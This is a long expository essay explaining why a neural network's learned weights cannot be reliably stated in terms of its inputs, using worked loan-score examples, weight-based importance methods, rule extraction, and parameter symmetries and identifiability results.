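# Why a neural network's learned weights cannot be reliably stated in terms of its inputs, and what retraining changes

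## What it means to read a weight in terms of the inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by fitting the function to examples, such as past loan applications with their outcomes or photographs with their labels. After training, the weights and the layout of the network together determine every output. In the simplest statistical models, each weight belongs to one input variable, so its meaning can be stated in terms of that variable. Most weights in a neural network do not belong to a single input variable, and retraining the network on new data can change both their values and their roles in the computation. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the weights and why. For example, a bank that must give an applicant a reason for a refusal needs different information from an engineer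 looking for a fault.

### A linear loan score

Consider a lender that scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt

where income and debt are in thousands of dollars. Income and debt are the input attributes, the variables that someone gives to the model. The coefficient 0.5 means that if two applicants have the same debt and one earns a thousand dollars more, that applicant's score is half a point higher. The coefficient −0.3 means that an extra thousand dollars of debt, at the same income, lowers the score by 0.3. Both statements hold for every applicant, whatever the starting income or debt, and neither depends on the other coefficient.

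Reading a weight in terms of the inputs relies on a one-to-one correspondence between parameters and input variables, which more complex models lose (Hechtlinger, 2016, *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*). *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) gives three reasons why a linear model is considered interpretable: its attributes come from observation, each coefficient gives a signed contribution, and the contributions add up without interfering with one another. In neuroscience, where researchers fit such models to brain activity, *Beyond linear regression* (2022) treats reading individual weights as the strictest definition of interpretability, because it requires both inputs people can name and a linear mapping.

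*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls the general property decomposability. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The loan score is decomposable, but a linear model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not, because a coefficient explains very little when nobody can name the attribute it applies to.

Lipton also warned that linear weights can be fragile. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Likewise, if the lender adds a third attribute to the loan score, the coefficient on income becomes the effect of income when debt and the third attribute are both held fixed, which is a different quantity. The size of a coefficient also doesn't show how much an attribute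 matters. If income is measured in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, its coefficient changes from 0.5 to 0.0005, but every score stays the same. For this reason, *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) treats size as a measure of importance only when the attributes are normalized. Even then, a coefficient that describes the formula exactly may describe borrowers badly, because, as *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out, an uninformative attribute can receive a large weight and an informative one a weight near zero, often when attributes are correlated.

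### From the loan score to a network

A neural network computes intermediate values, called hidden units, between the attributes and the score. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias, counted here as one of the weights), and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Hidden units are arranged in layers, and the values of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinear function, the network would be equivalent to a linear model with one coefficient per attribute.

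A very small network for the same lender, with all biases at zero, might be:

h₁ = max(0, 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt)

h₂ = max(0, 0.4 × debt − 0.1 × income)

score = h₁ − 2 × h₂

For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5, h₂ is zero, and another thousand dollars of debt lowers the score by 0.3 points, as before. At the same income and a debt of 20, h₂ is positive, and another thousand lowers the score by 1.1 points. The effect of debt changes once debt exceeds a quarter of income, so it now depends on income. Craven (1996) made the general point in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that in a network with hidden layers, one usually cannot determine the effect of an attribute in isolation, because the values of other attributes may alter it.

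The weight 2 multiplies h₂, which combines income and debt. In terms of those inputs, the weight means that the score drops by two points for every point by which 0.4 × debt exceeds 0.1 × income. This description is accurate, but it involves both attributes and depends on two other weights. If later training changes 0.4 and 0.1, the description will no longer be correct, even if the 2 stays the same.

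In this example, h₂ has a simple description, debt above a quarter of income, because the numbers are few and round. Hidden units in trained networks can rarely be described so simply. Craven notes that a pattern that means something in the problem domain often corresponds to values across many hidden units, and that each hidden unit may be part of many such patterns.

Training starts from random weights. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers. In gradient descent, the computer uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the cost, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Retraining from scratch means training a new network from initial weights, on the old data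 or new data. Fine-tuning means continuing to train from an existing network's weights.

Because the weights are hard to read, much practical work computes attributions instead. An attribution is a score for how much an input attribute contributes to one prediction, or to a model's predictions overall. One example is the input gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to one attribute at a given input. For debt, it is −0.3 for the first applicant above and −1.1 for the second. Another is the Shapley value, which the SHAP method estimates. It is the average change in the prediction when an attribute is added, taken over every possible order of adding the attributes, starting from a baseline prediction. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect the growth of such methods with the question of why a model made a particular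 decision.

### Exactly, briefly and stably

"Expressed in terms of the inputs" can mean at least three things, and neural networks do very differently on them.

What a network's weights compute can always be stated exactly in terms of its inputs, because the network is a formula in those inputs. Substituting the expressions for h₁ and h₂ into the last line above gives the score in terms of income and debt alone. A network with a billion weights has a longer formula of the same kind. When the inputs and output are all yes or no, if-then rules can replace the arithmetic. Craven works through a case with five attributes, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. Three rules describe this network's behaviour completely, and one of them gives the answer "yes" whenever the first three attributes are true.

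Stating a weight in terms of the inputs is harder if the statement must be *brief* enough to understand. With n yes/no attributes there are 3ⁿ candidate rules of this type, since a rule can require an attribute to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. At twenty attributes that is about 3.5 billion candidates. Lipton calls the brief sense simulatability, meaning that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. By this standard a linear model with thousands of attributes can do worse than a compact neural network. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that anything less than a complete listing of parameters and hidden-unit values loses some of the information behind a prediction, so explanations must discard more as models grow. He does not think this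 rules out useful explanations, since they may describe the model at a different level from its parameters.

The remaining sense is *stably*, meaning that the reading should still hold after someone retrains the model. For linear models, Lipton could point to a proof that training converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset (provided the attributes do not duplicate one another). He found no such guarantee for deep networks. The unique solution for a linear model can still differ between datasets, so the lender's 0.5 may well become 0.4 next year, but the number will still mean points per thousand dollars of income. In the small network, the weight's role can change too. After retraining, h₂ might become max(0, 0.3 × income − 0.5 × debt), and the weight that once penalized heavy borrowing would then act on something closer to spare income.

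### Weights, function and learned features

Someone trying to understand a network could examine several things, of which the weights are the most direct. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how an earlier value in the network affects a later one, so it makes sense only to someone who understands both values. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) observes that variables inside a network typically lack any interpretation, though its inputs and outputs may have one.

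The realized function is the input-output function that a given set of weights computes, and one can study it without examining the weights themselves. Hechtlinger trained a network with two hidden layers to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using only which words each review contained. He averaged the input gradients over the 25,000 test reviews to get one number per word, then classified the reviews using those numbers as linear coefficients. This linear rule agreed with the network on 24,907 reviews, or 99.6 per cent, though nobody had read the network's weights. The comparison covered only the yes-or-no decisions of one network, on a task where single words such as "excellent" and "worst" are strong clues. Gradients can be much less reliable elsewhere. Lipton cautions that changing a single pixel in an image may produce a very different map of which pixels matter.

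Learned features are patterns that a network represents internally, usually as directions in the space of hidden-unit values. One feature might be a combination of units that responds to car wheels, for instance. Features are easier to name than weights, but naming them does not explain the weights. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the parameters, together with the nonlinear functions and the rest of the architecture, implement the network's mechanisms, while feature directions describe what goes into and comes out of those mechanisms. Some recent work tries to connect the two. For example, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weights into components and describes each by the learned features it reads or writes. If this succeeds, weights can be described in terms of features, but those features must still be described in terms of input attributes.

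### The argument in four premises

The case against a reliable reading of the weights in terms of the inputs rests on four premises:

1. Past the first layer, a weight multiplies a mixture of input attributes and has no attribute of its own.
2. The realized function does not fix the weights, since different weights can compute the same function.
3. The data do not fix the realized function, since different functions can fit the same examples about equally well.
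4. Retraining makes these choices again, and on new data it makes them for a changed target.

If all four premises are true, an interpretation of a weight in this year's network may not apply to the weight in the same position in next year's. One premise can be false without the others being false, and different evidence counts against each.

The claim about mixtures does not apply to the first layer. In image networks, those weights attach directly to the red, green and blue channels, and Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers often display them as pictures. For deeper layers, researchers can try to relate weights to the inputs by multiplying the weights of successive layers together and ignoring the nonlinear steps. Voss and colleagues do this, often usefully, but they also show that it can mislead. In their example, a hidden unit detects boundaries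 between fine and coarse texture, and a unit two layers earlier excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so a strong influence appears to be absent. Olah also mentions special architectures in which linearity allows all the operations to be described in terms of inputs and outputs.

A network whose later weights people can read one at a time would be a more direct challenge. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers a possible example in language models trained with most weights forced to zero. It proposes a test for single weights and reports encouraging results, but describes individual weights as the wrong units to interpret in ordinary dense models. A weight can also pass such a test because it has a clear role inside the network, even if it doesn't correspond to any input attribute.

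A network's function does not uniquely determine its weights. In the small loan network, swapping h₁ and h₂ along with all their weights leaves every applicant's score the same. Such a change is called a parameter symmetry. It does not change input gradients or Shapley values, which depend only on the realized function. If relabellings like this were proved to be the only way the weights could vary without changing the function, the premise would matter much less, because the weights could then be recovered in every respect that matters.

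Attributions lose this protection when several functions fit the data, because two equally accurate networks may then give different slopes for debt. If networks trained on the same data with different seeds gave the same outputs and attributions, even for unusual applicants, the choice among functions would matter little in practice.

The premise that retraining changes the meaning of units is the one that early researchers most openly assumed to be false. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, which concerns networks built from human-written rules and then trained further, states that almost every method for extracting rules from networks assumes that training does not significantly shift the meaning of units. This assumption let researchers use the units' original labels in the extracted rules. The assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning, where units already have roles when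 training begins, than for retraining from scratch, where nothing ties a unit in the new network to the unit in the same position in the old one. Measurements showing that units keep their roles through an update, even if the weights change, would count against the premise for that kind of update.

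## How hidden layers mix the inputs

The first of the four premises is that a weight beyond the first layer does not correspond to any single input attribute. A network with two hidden units is large enough to test this.

### A network with two hidden units

Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose a lender's network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

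h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

score = h₁ + h₂

No sensible lender would want this formula, since it rewards some applicants for borrowing more. But the arithmetic is easy because every weight is 1 or −1 except the bias, which is −2.

The unit h₁ is active, meaning above zero, when income exceeds debt. h₂ is active when income and debt total more than 2, or $20,000. These two conditions divide applicants into four groups, and within each group the score is a linear formula.

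| Active units | Applicants | Score | Effect of one more unit of income | Effect of one more unit of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | debt below income, total below 2 | x₁ − x₂ | +1 | −1 |
| h₂ only | debt above income, total above 2 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | +1 | +1 |
| both | debt below income, total above 2 | 2x₁ − 2 | +2 | 0 |
| neither | debt above income, total below 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An applicant with an income of 1.5 and no debt scores 1.5. The score falls to 1.0 as debt rises to 0.5, where h₂ also becomes active. The effects of debt through h₁ and h₂ then cancel, so the score stays at 1.0 until debt reaches 1.5. Beyond that, h₁ is zero, and each further $10,000 of debt adds 1 to the score.

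The effect of debt on the score is therefore −1, 0 or +1, depending on both income and debt. The two weights in the last layer are both 1, and neither describes the effect of debt. The first-layer weights on debt are −1 and +1, but neither gives its effect on the score for all applicants. To find that effect for a given applicant, one multiplies the weights along each path from debt to the score and adds the products for the paths that run through active units.

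### Exact coefficients, region by region

The same reasoning applies to ReLU networks of any size. For a given input, applying ReLU to a value is the same as multiplying it by 1 or 0. The full list of ones and zeros, one for each hidden unit, is the activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern form a region. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that the network is exactly linear within each region and give a formula for the coefficients. With two hidden layers, it is

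score = (W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁) x + constant

Here x is the list of attributes, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the tables of weights between successive layers. D₁ and D₂ contain the ones and zeros for the two hidden layers. The product in brackets gives one coefficient per attribute. Multiplying out the two-unit loan network in the same way, with a single D, gives the last two columns of the table above.

To find the coefficients for a particular applicant, one runs the applicant's data through the network, notes which units are active and multiplies the weights. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) also works out the region in which the resulting formula holds. According to a theorem in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026), the formulas in neighbouring regions differ by the contribution of the one hidden unit that switches on or off at the boundary. In the loan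 example, when an applicant crosses from the "h₁ only" group into the "both" group, the formula gains the term x₁ + x₂ − 2 and changes from x₁ − x₂ to 2x₁ − 2.

Although a deep weight doesn't correspond to any single attribute, every attribute has an exact coefficient at almost every input. *SpecXAI* (2023) therefore argues that such a network is "effectively" interpretable for a specific input. That is a fair description for a single applicant, because the coefficients are not approximations.

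It is much harder to say which other applicants the coefficients apply to. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows how to describe a region with one inequality per hidden unit. The loan network needs only two, but a network with 160 hidden units may need up to 160, each of which can involve every attribute.

A network can also have a very large number of regions. Sudjianto and colleagues built a small network with two attributes and six hidden units, and it already had 22. In general, the number can grow as fast as k to the power dL, where k is the number of units per layer, d the number of attributes and L the number of hidden layers. Most of these regions contain no real data, so Sudjianto and colleagues counted only those with at least one training example.

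Even so, the number of regions was high for credit data that the scoring company FICO had released for a competition on explainable machine learning. The network had four hidden layers of 40 units and used 35 attributes. Its roughly 7,900 training examples fell into 7,423 regions, so there was almost one linear formula per example. Of these regions, 98.2 per cent contained either a single example or only examples with the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues considered the formulas in such regions unreliable, and interpreted only those in regions with enough examples.

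The network was simpler than the number of regions suggests, because many of the formulas had similar coefficients. When Sudjianto and colleagues merged neighbouring regions with similar formulas and fitted a new linear model to each merged group, only one group was left. They concluded that logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, was sufficient for this dataset. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models had an average AUC of 0.805 on test data, against 0.800 for the original networks. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.) Thousands of regions can therefore amount to one overall relationship with small variations. But the merged model replaces the network, so its coefficients describe the original only approximately. Researchers are still studying how regions are distributed near the data, and *On the Local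 Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) develops a theory that connects this distribution with robustness.

Coefficients that change sign between regions are a more serious obstacle to a single overall reading. Sudjianto and colleagues explain that if an attribute has large positive coefficients in some regions and large negative ones in others, either its own effect is nonlinear or it interacts with other attributes. One example was a network that predicted defaults on home loans. It had ten hidden units and 62 regions, which they merged into three groups of borrowers, with a slightly better test AUC (0.839 against 0.832). A longer time horizon for the prediction went with a lower risk of default among the weakest borrowers and a higher risk among the strongest, a reversal that a single coefficient for the horizon would have hidden. They considered this reversal consistent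 with credit theory.

An average of the slopes can completely hide an effect that changes direction. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, trained a network on simulated data in which the outcome was the square of one attribute, minus half of another, plus a little noise, while a third attribute had no effect. The average slope for the squared attribute was about zero, the same as for the irrelevant one. The standard deviation of the slopes distinguished them, since it was about 2 for the squared attribute and almost zero for the irrelevant one. The same thing happens with real data. In a network trained on daily electricity demand in Madrid, the effect of temperature was negative in cold weather, when warmer days need less heating, and positive in hot weather, when they need more air conditioning.

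### Garson's and Olden's importance scores

People who use small networks in ecology, hydrology and chemistry have often wanted a single number for each attribute, calculated directly from the weights. The two methods that became standard both multiply the weights along each path from an attribute to the output. In the formulas below, wᵢⱼ is the weight from attribute i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output.

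Garson published his algorithm in 1991. It first calculates each attribute's share of each hidden unit, using absolute values so that all the shares are positive:

rᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ vⱼ|

The algorithm then adds up an attribute's shares over all hidden units and divides by the total for all attributes, so that the results sum to 100 per cent. Kingston, Maier and Lambert describe this form in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. The output weight vⱼ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share. A hidden unit with almost no influence on the output therefore counts as much as one that dominates it. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* lists the missing output weights as a drawback of the original algorithm. Some researchers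 use a modified version that multiplies each share by |vⱼ| before adding, as in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*.

The connection-weight method of Olden and colleagues keeps the signs and leaves out the scaling, as *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021) shows by setting the two formulas side by side:

importanceᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

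In the two-unit loan network, every product has an absolute value of 1. Garson's algorithm therefore gives income and debt half of h₁ and half of h₂ each, which comes to 50 per cent per attribute in either version. Olden's method gives income 1 + 1 = 2 and debt −1 + 1 = 0.

Olden's scores of 2 and 0 are the exact coefficients for applicants with both units active, because the method sums over every path as if every hidden unit were active. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that the method ignores all biases and activation functions. This would not matter if the hidden units were linear, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out. In a ReLU network, however, few or no inputs may activate every unit. The score of 0 for debt is wrong for loan applicants with only one active unit.

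Garson's algorithm avoids that error because absolute values cannot cancel. But its figure of 50 per cent does not show that debt lowers some scores and raises others. Kingston and colleagues also object that when an attribute has a positive effect through one hidden unit and a negative effect through another, its overall importance should shrink, but Garson's algorithm makes it grow.

Neither Olden's nor Garson's formula includes biases, so changing only the biases in the loan network leaves both methods' scores unchanged. Suppose that h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 10) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 10). For anyone with less than $100,000 of debt, both units are now active and the network's output is 2x₁ + 20, so debt has no effect. Olden's score of zero for debt is now correct, and Garson's 50 per cent is badly wrong. Since debt does matter in the original network, no score calculated without the biases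 could be right for both networks.

The two methods agree when the signs do not conflict. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* uses a network to estimate the amounts of two similar chemicals, 2-NP and 4-NP, in a mixture. The inputs are two electric currents, one associated with each chemical. In the first three hidden units of the network for 2-NP, every path from the 2-NP current has a positive product and every path from the 4-NP current has a negative one. Over those units, Garson's original formula gives about 58 per cent for the 2-NP current and 42 per cent for the 4-NP current, while Olden's gives 2.09 and −1.52. Both rank the 2-NP current first, and Olden's scores also show that the currents push the estimate in opposite directions.

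### Testing the scores

The best-known test strongly favoured Olden's connection weights method. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used a real ecological dataset, where nobody knew the true importance of each attribute. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) used Monte Carlo simulation to generate artificial data with relationships they had defined, so they could compare each method's ranking of the attributes with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the attributes correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

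The test depended on each attribute having one true rank. In the two-unit loan network, the true rank of debt is unclear because debt has a strong effect on some applicants and none on others. A good result in the simulation is therefore evidence for Olden's method where attributes have a consistent overall effect, but weaker evidence where effects change sign.

Kingston and colleagues ran a smaller test with a time series in which each value depended on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, with weights of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. A network with those three inputs and no hidden units learned similar connection weights of 0.32, −0.68 and −0.56. A second network with 15 inputs and two hidden units predicted the noisy data just as well, with an error of 0.542 compared with 0.544 for the first. Its largest connection weights, about 3.5 each, were for the values twelve and thirteen steps earlier,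 which are not in the true formula. Kingston and colleagues took this as a sign that the second network had learned the wrong relationship, which could not be seen from its prediction error.

The scores may also have been misleading. A connection weight of 3.5 is more than ten times the true effect of the most recent value. If it were an actual slope, the two networks' predictions should have looked very different, but they almost overlapped on a plot. The nonlinear hidden units probably passed on much less of those two inputs than the weights suggest.

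Different starting weights can change an attribute's rank. To examine this problem, *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights* (Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa, 2021) used a voting procedure to compare rankings from three weight-based methods, Garson's, Olden's and Yoon's. The rankings were fairly stable on artificial datasets but much less so on real ones. The 2004 test also used artificial data, so its result may not extend to real data.

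Scores based on slopes can be steadier than Olden's scores. Pizarroso and colleagues trained networks with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units on the simulated data with the squared attribute, using 50 different sets of starting weights for each size. Once the networks had enough units to predict well, the average slopes and their spread barely varied. Those data had only three attributes and little noise, so slopes may vary more on real datasets. According to Pizarroso and colleagues, slopes are steadier because they depend on how well the network predicts, whereas Olden's scores depend heavily on the network's size and starting weights.

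The documentation for the two weight-based methods describes some of these limits. *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, from the manual for NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R, states that the algorithm cannot show the direction of an effect and works only for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The same manual's *Variable importance using connection weights* advises users to interpret Olden's scores only relative to one another within a model, not to compare them between models. A lender who follows this advice cannot use the scores to find out whether debt became more important after retraining.

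### Extracting rules

In the 1990s, several researchers tried to turn trained networks into if-then rules that experts could read. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes one of the more successful attempts. Their method starts from rules written by experts, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. A program turns these rules into a network by giving each conclusion its own hidden unit and adding extra units for alternatives. It sets the weights so that the network initially gives the same answers as the rules, and adds weak links that training can strengthen. Most hidden units therefore have a name before training begins.

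To get rules back out after training, Towell and Shavlik assumed that the units had kept their meanings. They also assumed that each unit was always either fully on or fully off, so they could treat it as a yes-or-no statement. They reported that inspecting their trained networks supported both assumptions.

The most direct way to extract the rules is to search for every combination of active inputs that is enough to turn a unit on, but the number of combinations grows too quickly for a complete search. Towell and Shavlik instead grouped inputs with similar weights. In their example, a unit turns on when its weighted sum exceeds 10.9. Three inputs, A, C and F, have weights of about 6.1, and four others have weights of about 1.1. Any two of A, C and F turn the unit on, since their weights add up to 12.2. One of them together with all four weak inputs reaches only 10.5. The weak inputs therefore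 never change the result, and the unit's rule reduces to "at least two of A, C and F are active".

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. One was recognizing promoters, stretches of DNA that help start the reading of a gene. The experts' original rules classified only 50 per cent of the promoter examples correctly. On new examples, the extracted rules made no more errors than the networks they came from. In earlier tests the extracted rules had been significantly better than the networks, but this advantage disappeared after Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples. They called their promoter rules "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links.

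These results show that people can sometimes describe hidden units briefly and accurately in terms of the inputs. But the results depended on how Towell and Shavlik built the networks. The method did not work for ordinary networks with random starting weights, which they acknowledged violate its assumptions.

### Inputs that mean little on their own

Income and debt are meaningful on their own, so a lender who finds an exact coefficient for debt has learned something useful. In other applications, individual inputs mean very little by themselves.

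The promoter task is an intermediate case. Each example was a strand of 57 DNA bases, and a single base is almost no help in telling whether the strand contains a promoter. The extracted rules describe patterns of bases at particular positions. In one rule, a T at a certain position counts as strong evidence, while a G or an A there prevents the rule from being satisfied. A biologist can make sense of this because positions are measured from a fixed reference point, so the same position plays a similar role in every strand.

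Photographs usually have no such reference point. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 input values, and within one region, a ReLU network has an exact coefficient for each. The coefficient for the red value of the pixel in row 80, column 112 gives the effect of making that spot slightly redder in that particular image. If the camera moves a little, the same pixel may show grass instead of a dog's ear, so even a linear model with perfectly stable weights would give little insight.

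Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the effect of a token often depends on its neighbours. Putting "not" before "good" makes a film review more negative, while putting it before "bad" makes the review more positive. A single coefficient for "not" would average these effects, much as a single coefficient for temperature would average the effects of heating and air conditioning.

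A network must mix inputs like these to represent anything people would recognize, so much research on image and language networks looks for learned features instead of a meaning for each input.

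## Different weights that compute the same function

Simple arithmetic is enough to confirm the second premise, that different weights can compute the same function. How much this matters depends on how different those weights can be. Mathematicians answered much of that question for ReLU networks only in 2026.

### Swapping and rescaling units

The two-unit loan network computes a score by adding h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt. Swapping the order of the units leaves every score unchanged, but the first unit's debt weight goes from −1 to +1. It is then no longer true that more debt lowers the first unit's contribution to the score.

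Another option is to multiply the weights coming into h₁ by 10 and the weight going out of it by 0.1:

h₁ = max(0, 10x₁ − 10x₂)

score = 0.1 × h₁ + h₂

For an applicant with an income of 1.5 and no debt, h₁ is now 15 instead of 1.5, but it still adds 1.5 to the score. The weight on income has gone from 1 to 10, and no prediction has changed. This works because max(0, 10z) equals 10 × max(0, z). Any positive factor works if it also multiplies the unit's bias. A negative factor fails because ReLU would then pass the values it used to block.

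Rescaling a hidden unit is like changing an income column from dollars to thousands of dollars in a linear model. A lender can convert between the two because the column's units are known, but a hidden unit has no natural scale, so no outside standard determines whether a weight should be 1 or 10.

The nonlinear function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, allows another change. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all the weights into a tanh unit, including its bias, and all the weights out of it leaves the network's output the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit this sign-flip symmetry to a 1993 paper by Chen and colleagues. A layer of n tanh units has n! possible orders and 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which makes n! × 2ⁿ equivalent settings. For ten units, that is 3,715,891,200.

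Those billions of settings all contain the same ten units, differing only in the units' order and sign conventions. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that researchers in the 1990s saw an advantage in these copies. If the best setting of the weights has billions of equivalent copies, it is less surprising that training from different starting points produces networks that behave almost alike.

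Some common components allow even more sets of weights to compute the same function. A classifier with several outputs usually ends in softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Adding the same amount to an attribute's weight for every class doesn't change the probabilities, even in a model with no hidden units. If income has a weight of 0.5 for "repays" and 0.1 for "defaults", then weights of 0.4 and 0 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the two weights, 0.4 in both cases, affects them.

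The weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can vary even more without changing the function it computes. An attention layer multiplies its data by one table of weights to get "queries" and by another to get "keys", then compares the two. In the basic form of attention that Zhao and colleagues describe, the comparison depends only on the product of the two tables, so it stays the same if the first table is transformed by any invertible matrix and the second is adjusted to undo the change. If each query has 64 entries, that matrix has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and almost any single weight in either table can take almost any value.

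### Hidden symmetries

Reordering and rescaling are possible in every ReLU network. Some networks have further symmetries that depend on their particular weights. One example is

max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

Reversing the sign of all three arguments gives

max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, the first formula gives 3 + 0 + 0 and the second gives 0 + 1 + 2. They agree at every input because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, which makes the difference between them x₁ + x₂ − x₁ − x₂ = 0. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other, and a unit that is active for positive x₁ in the first formula is active for negative x₁ in the second. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) uses the term "hidden symmetries" for symmetries that go beyond reordering and positive rescaling.

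This symmetry holds only if the three sets of weights cancel exactly. If the first term becomes max(0, 1.001x₁), the two versions differ by 0.001x₁ and no longer compute the same function. The difference might go unnoticed in practice, because for x₁ between −10 and 10 the outputs differ by at most 0.01, even though every incoming weight has the opposite sign.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites Ramakrishnan's *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) for an example of sign flips that cancel in this way. Such cancellations are rare in networks with one hidden layer, where almost all settings of the weights have no symmetries except reordering and rescaling. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) credits this result to Petzka and colleagues.

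### Recovering the weights from the function

A network's weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function in a network of the same layout differ from them only by simple symmetries. These symmetries are reordering the hidden units and, depending on the activation function, positive rescaling (ReLU) or sign flips (tanh).

The loan network is identifiable. Suppose someone can get the score of any applicant but cannot see the weights. By trying many applicants, they find that the slope of the score changes along two lines, one where debt equals income and one where debt plus income equals 2. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, so each of the two units must produce one of the lines. The size of the change in slope at each line gives the products of that unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

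The next step is to find which side of its line each unit is active on. The score is flat for applicants with debt above income and a total below 2. If h₁ were active there, it would contribute slopes of −1 for income and +1 for debt. If h₂ were active there, it would contribute −1 for each. Neither contribution is zero, and the two do not cancel, so both units must be off there and active on the other side of their lines. Only the order and scale of the units are still unknown.

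The earliest general results are for tanh networks. In 1992 Sussmann proved that the function of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units determines its weights up to order and sign, provided the network has no superfluous units. In 1994 Fefferman gave conditions under which the same holds for deeper tanh networks. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) reports that Vlačić and Bölcskei later settled the question for tanh networks of any layout. Apart from degenerate cases, reordering units and flipping signs are the only ways to change a tanh network's weights without changing its function.

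Similar results for ReLU networks took longer. In 2020 Phuong and Lampert proved that networks whose layers never get wider from input to output have an open set of weights that are identifiable, apart from a negligible set of special cases. Also in 2020, Rolnick and Kording showed how to reconstruct a deep network from the places where its slope changes, if those places meet certain conditions. A first-layer unit switches on at a straight boundary, while a later unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's, so a crossing can reveal which unit comes first. Their method left ambiguous only the side of the boundary on which each unit in the last hidden layer is active. In 2023 Grigsby and colleagues extended the positive results to networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input.

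In May 2026 Grillo and Montúfar removed almost all the restrictions on layout by proving that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights, with no special cases left out of the comparison. Networks with a layer of one unit remain unsettled, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of them have no identifiable weights.

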